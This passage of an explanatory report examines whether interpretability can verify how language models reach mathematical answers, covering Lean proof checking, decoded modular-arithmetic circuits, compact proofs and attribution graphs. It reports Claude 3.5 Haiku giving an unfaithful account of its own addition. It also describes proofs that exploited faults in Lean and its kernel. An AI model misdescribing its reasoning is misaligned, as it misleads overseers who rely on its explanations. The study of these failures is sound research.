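# Can interpretability verify how a language model reaches its mathematical answers?

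## What it means to check a model's mathematical reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its developers train it on a vast body of writing instead of writing its methods by hand, and the training sets billions of internal numbers that determine what it does. Such models now do research mathematics, including the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Interpretability studies what happens inside these networks, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out the internal steps that lead from an input to an output.

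Whether interpretability can verify a model's mathematical reasoning depends on what "verify" means. People use the word for four different questions:

- Result: is the answer or theorem correct?
- Argument: does the written reasoning support it?
- Process: does the written reasoning describe the computation that produced the answer?
- Origin: where did the key idea come from?

A model can give a correct answer and a valid argument for it, yet wrongly describe how it reached that answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model described the school method of carrying the 1: 6 and 9 make 15, so write 5 and carry 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. This argument is valid, but the researchers found that the network had used two parallel paths, one estimating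 the rough size of the sum and the other computing its last digit exactly, and had combined them to get the answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful because it does not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Anthropic attributes the mismatch to how the model acquired each ability. The model probably learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of adding. The addition may involve more than these two paths, since the company's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

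A valid argument from true premises guarantees a correct answer, but an invalid argument can also produce one. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a mechanical test for both the result and the argument. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which every Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A computer can check such a list without understanding the subject. Lean, the proof checker that many AI developers use, has a richer logic than Hilbert's but works similarly. A central program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof against fixed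 rules.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, so it is worth checking which axioms those are. Lean has a command that lists them, and an ordinary proof should need at most three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, shows what can happen otherwise. Anthropic's genuine formal proof of that theorem takes 13 million lines, but the post presents a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean marked as checked. The bogus proof exploited a fault in how Lean slices strings. For a slice at an extremely distant position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code gave the whole string. These results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The trick was visible in the axiom list, which contained an extra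 entry recording that the proof relied on compiled code.

A fault in the kernel is more serious because it may not show up in the axiom list. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that exploited such a fault to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture in number theory. The fix came one hour after the formal report, according to the developers' postmortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpted under the title *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, an independent checker called nanoda did not have the same fault, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel fault and a separate bug in nanoda.

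The Lean Language Reference treats AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. For these, its section *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and checks that its statement matches a trusted copy. In its strictest mode, comparator also checks the proof with several independently written kernels. After a check like that, there is little doubt about the formal proof.

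Much more can go wrong before the kernel runs, when someone translates the mathematics into Lean. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can name a complicated statement TheRiemannHypothesis, and that a proof of it may have no bearing on the real hypothesis. The maintainers of Lean's main library have checked its versions of several famous statements, including the Riemann hypothesis. For anything else, an expert has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

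These errors are common, at least in the problem sets developers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems, many of them variants of one another, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, they had a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula that looks right can mean something else. Other faults are logical mistakes. One problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. Zero is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero never changes it, so nothing could meet the condition and the theorem was vacuously true.

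An AI system that writes its own formal statements can make the same mistakes. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the original problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts a translation only if Lean can process it and two language models from different developers both judge that it matches the original. This filter is sensible, but it relies on fallible judges, and formal checking was appealing because it did not need them.

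Even a perfect translation into formal language would not show how the model found the proof or where it came from. The kernel checks only the finished text, so the result is the same whether the model arrived at it through a new idea or through thousands of failed attempts.

### How a language model produces an answer

Questions about process concern the computation inside the model. Today's leading language models are mostly transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. The running activation at each position is usually called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study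 of Anthropic's models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to.

A standard layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At each position it calculates how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. For the input "36+59=", attention is how information about the 6 and the 9 reaches the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce an answer. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a table of learned numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies again, which lets it build new information out of what attention has gathered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for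 the residual stream as it enters the layer, these are:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The output h″ is the input to the next layer. Since every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token's list of numbers plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. Researchers can therefore split it into contributions from separate components, which is a large part of why transformers can be studied this way.

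After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop of sampling one token at a time produces both twenty-page proofs and answers to sums.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it has to produce a token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, cites a theoretical result that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve problems that require more sequential steps as the input grows. Writing intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, gets around the limit because each written token becomes input for the next pass. The chain of thought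 is a real part of the computation but not a complete record of it, because each token is produced by a full pass through all the layers, and the text does not show what happened during that pass.

Reading the activations directly is also hard, because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now mostly study features instead, which are directions in the space of activations, or units derived from the activations, that represent a recognisable property such as "this number ends in 6".

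### Holding a quantity and using it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. A common first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the model's activations. If the probe can tell which sums need a carry, the model represents the carry, but it may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction one of its principles. It compares interpretability with neuroscience and cites evidence for the distinction from both fields. Language models hold grammatical information that their task does not require. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

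Showing that a model uses a representation requires a causal intervention, which means changing an activation during a run to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Anthropic's researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas in the steps leading to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the answer, it would have kept answering "Austin".

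An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one of the brain regions involved in song disrupts singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, because the sudden silencing also upsets regions further along. Similarly, when researchers switch off an attention head in a language model (one of the units that make up an attention block), later components partly compensate, so the change in the output reflects the rest of the network as well as the missing head.

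A variable explanation identifies which quantities or concepts a model holds at some point, but not the steps that produced them. An algorithm explanation describes how the model turns some quantities into others. For example, suppose a model is computing the last digit of 36 + 59. If a feature for "ends in 5" is active midway through the network, and changing it changes the answer, that is a good variable explanation with evidence that the model uses the feature. The 5 could still have come from a memorised table of digit pairs, or from a procedure that adds 6 and 9 and drops the ten, and only an algorithm explanation would show which. The Dallas experiment falls between the two kinds of explanation, since it establishes that the model finds the state first and then its capital, but not how it gets from Texas to Austin.

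*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a complete explanation to include an algorithm that matches the model's behaviour and internal computation, and a mapping from each of the algorithm's variables to its location in the network. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an explanation should make predictions about new examples and be testable by intervention. Neither a probe nor a model's own written rationale meets these requirements on its own.

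### Why process and origin matter when a machine can check the proof

If a theorem has a checked formal proof and experts have confirmed its statement, people can believe it without knowing how the model found it. One reason to ask anyway is that much mathematics is never formally checked. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article in Hilbert's strict form. Models also produce estimates, proof sketches and opinions about which approach is likely to work, often with no formal statement to check them against. A reader can check a written argument line by line, whatever produced it. But when nobody has the time, or the text leaves gaps, it matters whether the written steps contributed to the model's answer.

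Knowing the process can also help predict errors. Pan and colleagues describe a study of models doing multi-step arithmetic without writing down the steps. The models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, even when it did. This shortcut worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. Test scores on the template alone would not have revealed this weakness. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that if there is evidence that a model has learned a definite algorithm, we can have some confidence about untested cases. That confidence is only as strong as the evidence that the model uses the same algorithm on those cases, and researchers usually identify the algorithm on a narrow set of inputs.

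Another question is whether people can understand the reasoning. Nesterov compares this with chess, where a neural network can beat a grandmaster but no one can tell from its numbers what insight about the game it is using. A proof is at least a text that people can read, though few will read one that is 13 million lines long. Even a short proof can leave out why anyone would have tried its central construction, which may be the most useful thing to know for a mathematician working on a related problem.

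## Small networks whose arithmetic has been fully decoded

The most complete explanations of a network's algorithm so far are for networks small enough to test on every possible input. When a network has one layer and one task, researchers can write its whole algorithm as a formula and compare the formula with everything the network does. They have only partly traced the arithmetic circuits in large models, such as the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59.

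### Addition on a circle

The standard example is addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

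To add, the trained network first converts each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113). The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 112. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so each number has a point on each of five circles.

Adding numbers modulo 113 now amounts to adding angles. The attention and feed-forward blocks do this with two identities from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2πk/113, these are:

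cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last step compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c and gives each candidate a score. Leaving out a constant weight for each frequency, and writing p for 113, the score is:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. A wrong candidate may give a cosine close to 1 at one frequency, but it will usually give a much lower one at another.

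In a smaller case, with p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, so the right answer is 8 mod 7 = 1.

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.56 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.14 |

With one frequency, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.62. Averaging two frequencies lowers the runner-up's score to 0.20. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer together, and the runner-up would score 0.998 at k = 1 alone, so a small error could change the answer. Combining several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the runner-up.

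Nanda and colleagues first tested this account by looking for the predicted structure in the weights. The table that converts numbers into activations had significant content at only six frequencies, five of which mattered later in the network. The final map from the 512 units of the feed-forward block to the scores was almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the map's size.

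The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all questions and candidate answers. When the researchers replaced the network's own scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the parts of the computation that the formula ignores had been making the network slightly worse.

Causal interventions supported the same conclusion. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the feed-forward activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

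The account is weakest for individual units. A simple expression in sines and cosines of one frequency captured at least 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 units. When the researchers replaced those units with the expression and left the other 79 unchanged, the loss rose by only 3%. "Fully decoded" therefore means that the formula accounts for nearly all of the behaviour, but describes how the units produce it only approximately.

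The formula also let the researchers follow the algorithm as it developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's loss stayed flat on both training and test questions, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly damaged its answers on the training questions. The network was moving from memorised answers to the formula, which its answers alone would not have revealed.

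*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 works by adding exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 (which is 3²) by 6 (which is 3³), one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. The same method works modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on this task used all the frequencies at once, which made multiplication look much harder to decode. The paper traces the difficulty to the way they had ordered the numbers. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. Number theory supplied this arrangement. For a task with no such theory, a network could look just as disordered, and it would be hard to know whether it was using a simple algorithm.

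### Same answers, different algorithms

The method that Nanda and colleagues found resembles turning a clock hand by one angle, then by another, and reading where it points. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a similar network can learn to add in a different way. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights held constant across inputs. Both networks learned to place numbers on circles, so a researcher who looked only at how they represented the inputs would probably have explained both the same way.

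The network with ordinary attention used the clock method, which requires multiplying quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Attention weights that vary with the input can do this multiplication. The network with constant attention instead took the point halfway between a and b. For any given sum, all the halfway points lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the halfway point. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

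At a single frequency, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The additional factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is the same for every candidate c, so it changes the margin between scores but not which candidate scores highest. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At k = 1, the clock method gives the right answer a score of 1.00 each time, while the pizza method gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza method fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the halfway points of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, so the method cannot distinguish their different sums.

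Using several circles covers most of these blind spots. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network down to one circle, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, compared with 91.4% with three. Three more circles were easy to see in the network's representation of the numbers but contributed little to its answers, so a visible pattern is not necessarily part of the computation.

Zhong and colleagues told the two methods apart by checking whether the network's score for the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. On their scale, 0 means that the distance accounts for all the variation in this score and 1 means that it is irrelevant. The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in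 its scores, but the clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%. Researchers who hadn't thought of the pizza method might have taken 75% as reasonable support for the clock.

The method a network learns depends on details such as its width and how strongly its attention varies, and small changes can abruptly switch it between methods. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others don't use circles at all. An explanation confirmed for one network may therefore be false for another with the same training data and accuracy.

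### The dispute over group multiplication

Two research teams have also disagreed about the same kind of network, trained to combine two elements of a group. This task generalises modular addition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, called S₅, where combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters.

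Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine elements of S₅ and concluded that they multiply matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations of a circle, which makes the clock method a special case. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

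1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply this by the inverse of c's matrix and add up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is largest when c = ab.

The network's input tables could have used up to 120 dimensions but used only 17, exactly the number that two particular representations need. These representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the matrix for ab in the larger representation raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

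Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial one-dimensional case. In their account, each unit tests a simple fact about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it moves object 1 to position 5. This happens when one rearrangement sends object 1 to some intermediate position and the other sends whatever is there to position 5. The unit assigns the five possible intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input, and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so the values cancel if the positions match. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify any rearrangement. All the rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset, which gives the account its name.

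Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. Removing the units that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. They also predicted that, if all that matters is whether the two values cancel, reversing the signs of both would not harm accuracy, while reversing only one would drastically reduce it. Average accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset account equally well.

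Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the individual units correctly but had missed how they work together. The larger of the two representations acts on four-dimensional space, where each of the 120 matrices shuffles the same five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. In the networks that fit this account, a unit's weights come from a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. This explains why the weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed, and why they take the same value across each coset, as Stander and colleagues had noticed.

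The new account also explains how the units produce the right answer together. The sum of all 25 contributions for a candidate depends only on how that candidate differs from the correct answer, whatever the inputs. The same account explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. A complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one.

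Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. Other results could have refuted the coset account, but results in this direction were weak evidence for it, because a network that worked differently also produced them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had proposed a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network answers at least a certain percentage of all possible inputs correctly. Unlike the Lean proofs in the previous section, this proof is about the network's own weights.

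Anyone can prove such a theorem by running the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but the calculation is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to shorten the proof. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume that the missing part lowers accuracy as much as possible. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. A false explanation cannot lead to a false theorem, because the proof uses the actual weights, but it does lead to a poor guarantee, often 0%.

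The earlier sum modulo 7 shows how the shortcut works. With frequencies 1 and 2, the ideal formula scores the right answer 0.80 higher than the runner-up. By symmetry, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one calculation covers them all. A real network's scores would differ somewhat from the formula's. But if a second calculation showed that these differences never reduce the lead by 0.80 or more, the network would get every sum right.

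Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. The researchers trained 151 of these networks, which had a single attention layer and no feed-forward block. The algorithm turned out to be simple: attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies whatever gets the most weight. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. A few of them show the trade-off, with averages over the 151 networks:

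| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its parts and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to group cases together | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

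The step from the first row to the second cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It relies on a proof that if one of these networks is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. Further cuts in computation lowered the guarantee more, because the explanation was not exact and the proofs had to assume the worst case. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, as it should be if the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is.

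Wu and colleagues applied the same test to the dispute over S₅, using 100 trained networks. The coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and the check took about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half. The researchers found that many of these failed networks departed from the explanation, for example by leaving out some of the 25 pairs. All 100 networks had fit the looser descriptions from the two earlier papers, so without attempting the proofs the team might not have noticed that it understood only about half of them.

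A poor guarantee is less informative than a good one, because someone has to translate the explanation into a proof by hand, and a good explanation can yield a poor guarantee if the translation is bad. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have badly translated the coset account, which contains correct observations.

Compact proofs are hard to use on larger networks mainly because small errors add up. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, one important table of attention weights is the product of four matrices, and a simple pattern describes the whole table well. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. In practice the errors mostly cancel, but a proof has to include the reason they do, and Gross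 and colleagues suspect that often there is no short one. They suggest that future work might settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case, although this would give up the certainty that made proofs attractive.

More recent work extends the approach but does not remove this obstacle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for scoring explanations from any source on both accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how, in principle, to build such a proof for a network with many layers, using features found by a tool called a crosscoder. The error after each layer is at most the previous layer's error, multiplied by the most the current layer can magnify it, plus any new error the current layer introduces. If every layer could double an error, thirty layers could multiply it by about a billion. The paper's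 contribution is a measure of one source of new error, which arises when several features act on the same unit.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a more modest guarantee that works on larger models. It certifies that the choice of components in a circuit is stable, but does not establish what algorithm those components carry out. On a standard image-recognition test, its circuits reached 95% accuracy on their own, compared with 83% for circuits found by a baseline method.

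### Many explanations for one network

The group dispute ended with an account that included both rival explanations. Such an account may not always exist, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an experiment that shows how serious this problem can be. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. People can build XOR from simpler logical operations in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to find out which of these ways the network used, and where in the network.

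The network was so small that the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be interpreted as logical operations in more than 500 consistent ways on average, or about 45,000 in total. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 places altogether. Most of these explanations contradict one another, since they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

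As the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Preferring the simplest reading did not narrow the choice to one, because many were about equally simple.

XOR is an extreme case, since it has only four possible inputs and the tests check only whether each answer is right. The same researchers found that training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. The test for the addition modulo 113 formula is much harder, because the formula has to match the scores of 113 candidates on each of 12,769 questions, which is over 1.4 million numbers. Far fewer algorithms could do that, though the wrong formula still achieved 75% on the pizza network, which is a reason for caution. A larger network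 can also have many explanations. The last few layers of one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

The interventions have a different problem. Many researchers rely on a standard called causal abstraction. An algorithm meets this standard if its variables can be mapped to the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Suppose a network must say whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both unmatched. An algorithm might first work out whether the left pair matches and store the result. To test whether the network does this, researchers run it on two inputs, take the part of the activation that supposedly stores the result in one run, copy it into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The success rate is called interchange intervention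 accuracy.

The stored result may be spread over many units, so researchers train the mapping to find it. They usually allow only linear mappings, which in effect rotate the activation so that the variable lines up with certain coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important assumption is that activations keep enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and write back an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the mapping may be performing the computation attributed to the network.

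Their experiments showed that this can happen. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With non-linear mappings, the proposed algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in models whose weights were still random. This is a serious failure of the test, because those models cannot be running the algorithm. The algorithm also aligned with small trained models that could not do the task.

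One response is to keep the mappings linear. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, when the model could do the task. The account of modular addition meets this standard, since the sines and cosines of a + b lie along straight directions in the activations. But a linear test will miss anything a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks sometimes store information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but researchers can at least report how complex their mappings are. As training went on, simpler and simpler mappings were enough to score well, so a high score means more when the mapping is simple.

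Sutter and colleagues also point out that their theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In their experiments, however, the random models still passed when tested on examples held back from training. Separating real explanations from artificial ones would probably require new inputs that differ more from those used to fit the mapping.

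*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers stricter standards. Researchers could require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They could also require it to pass several independent kinds of test. Nanda and colleagues came close to the second standard by combining evidence from weights, outputs and interventions, and compact proofs add another kind of test. None of this guarantees that only one explanation will survive.

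The alternative is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it, rather than require a single one. There is a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. This approach is reasonable for predicting answers on familiar inputs, but less satisfactory for finding out how a network reached an answer or when it might fail. For example, clock and pizza networks can both add correctly, but only a pizza network has less room for error when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

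## Tracing how language models do arithmetic

A large language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers usually trace how it produced one particular answer. One detailed method is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing a single output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller, 18-layer model.

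### How an attribution graph works

The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its units, called features, reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and every later block. Training penalises the transcoder when its output differs from that of the original blocks and when many features are active at once. The second penalty makes the features sparse. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, but only about 235 were active at a typical position in the text. Sparse features are often easy to interpret, and researchers call a full set of them a dictionary.

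Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the features gives a replacement model that, on its own, only roughly copies the original. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. The researchers therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt they study. At every layer and position, they add back whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention weights (and some rescaling factors) at their values from the original run. The adjusted replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute that output differently.

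With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph has an edge for each such effect:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

For example, if s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. If the other edges into t are 0.5 and −0.2, the total input to t is 0.9, and t becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold.

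Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test this hypothesis with causal interventions, strengthening or suppressing groups of features in the original model.

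### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, the last-digit path starts with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other features respond to the rough size of each number and activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to one for sums near 92. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. A third path estimates the sum with medium precision.

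The features for pairs of inputs work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them as an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum. Each number contributes to a feature's input, and the feature is active when the contributions add up to more than zero. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions from those pairs would have a positive total. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them would also have a positive total, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well.

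The interventions mostly agreed with the graph and support separate paths for size and last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the size estimate stayed largely intact. The model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic would predict.

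Haiku's explanation, the school method of carrying the 1, does not match these paths. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) also traced the answer "95" in the conversation where they asked for that explanation, and found the same features as when Haiku was given only the sum. This rules out Haiku having used a different method there.

The model also uses the same features for additions that are not written out as sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. That year is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This suggests that the model reuses a piece of arithmetic rather than simply recalling a memorised answer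 to 36 + 59. It is still unclear how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

### Heuristic neurons

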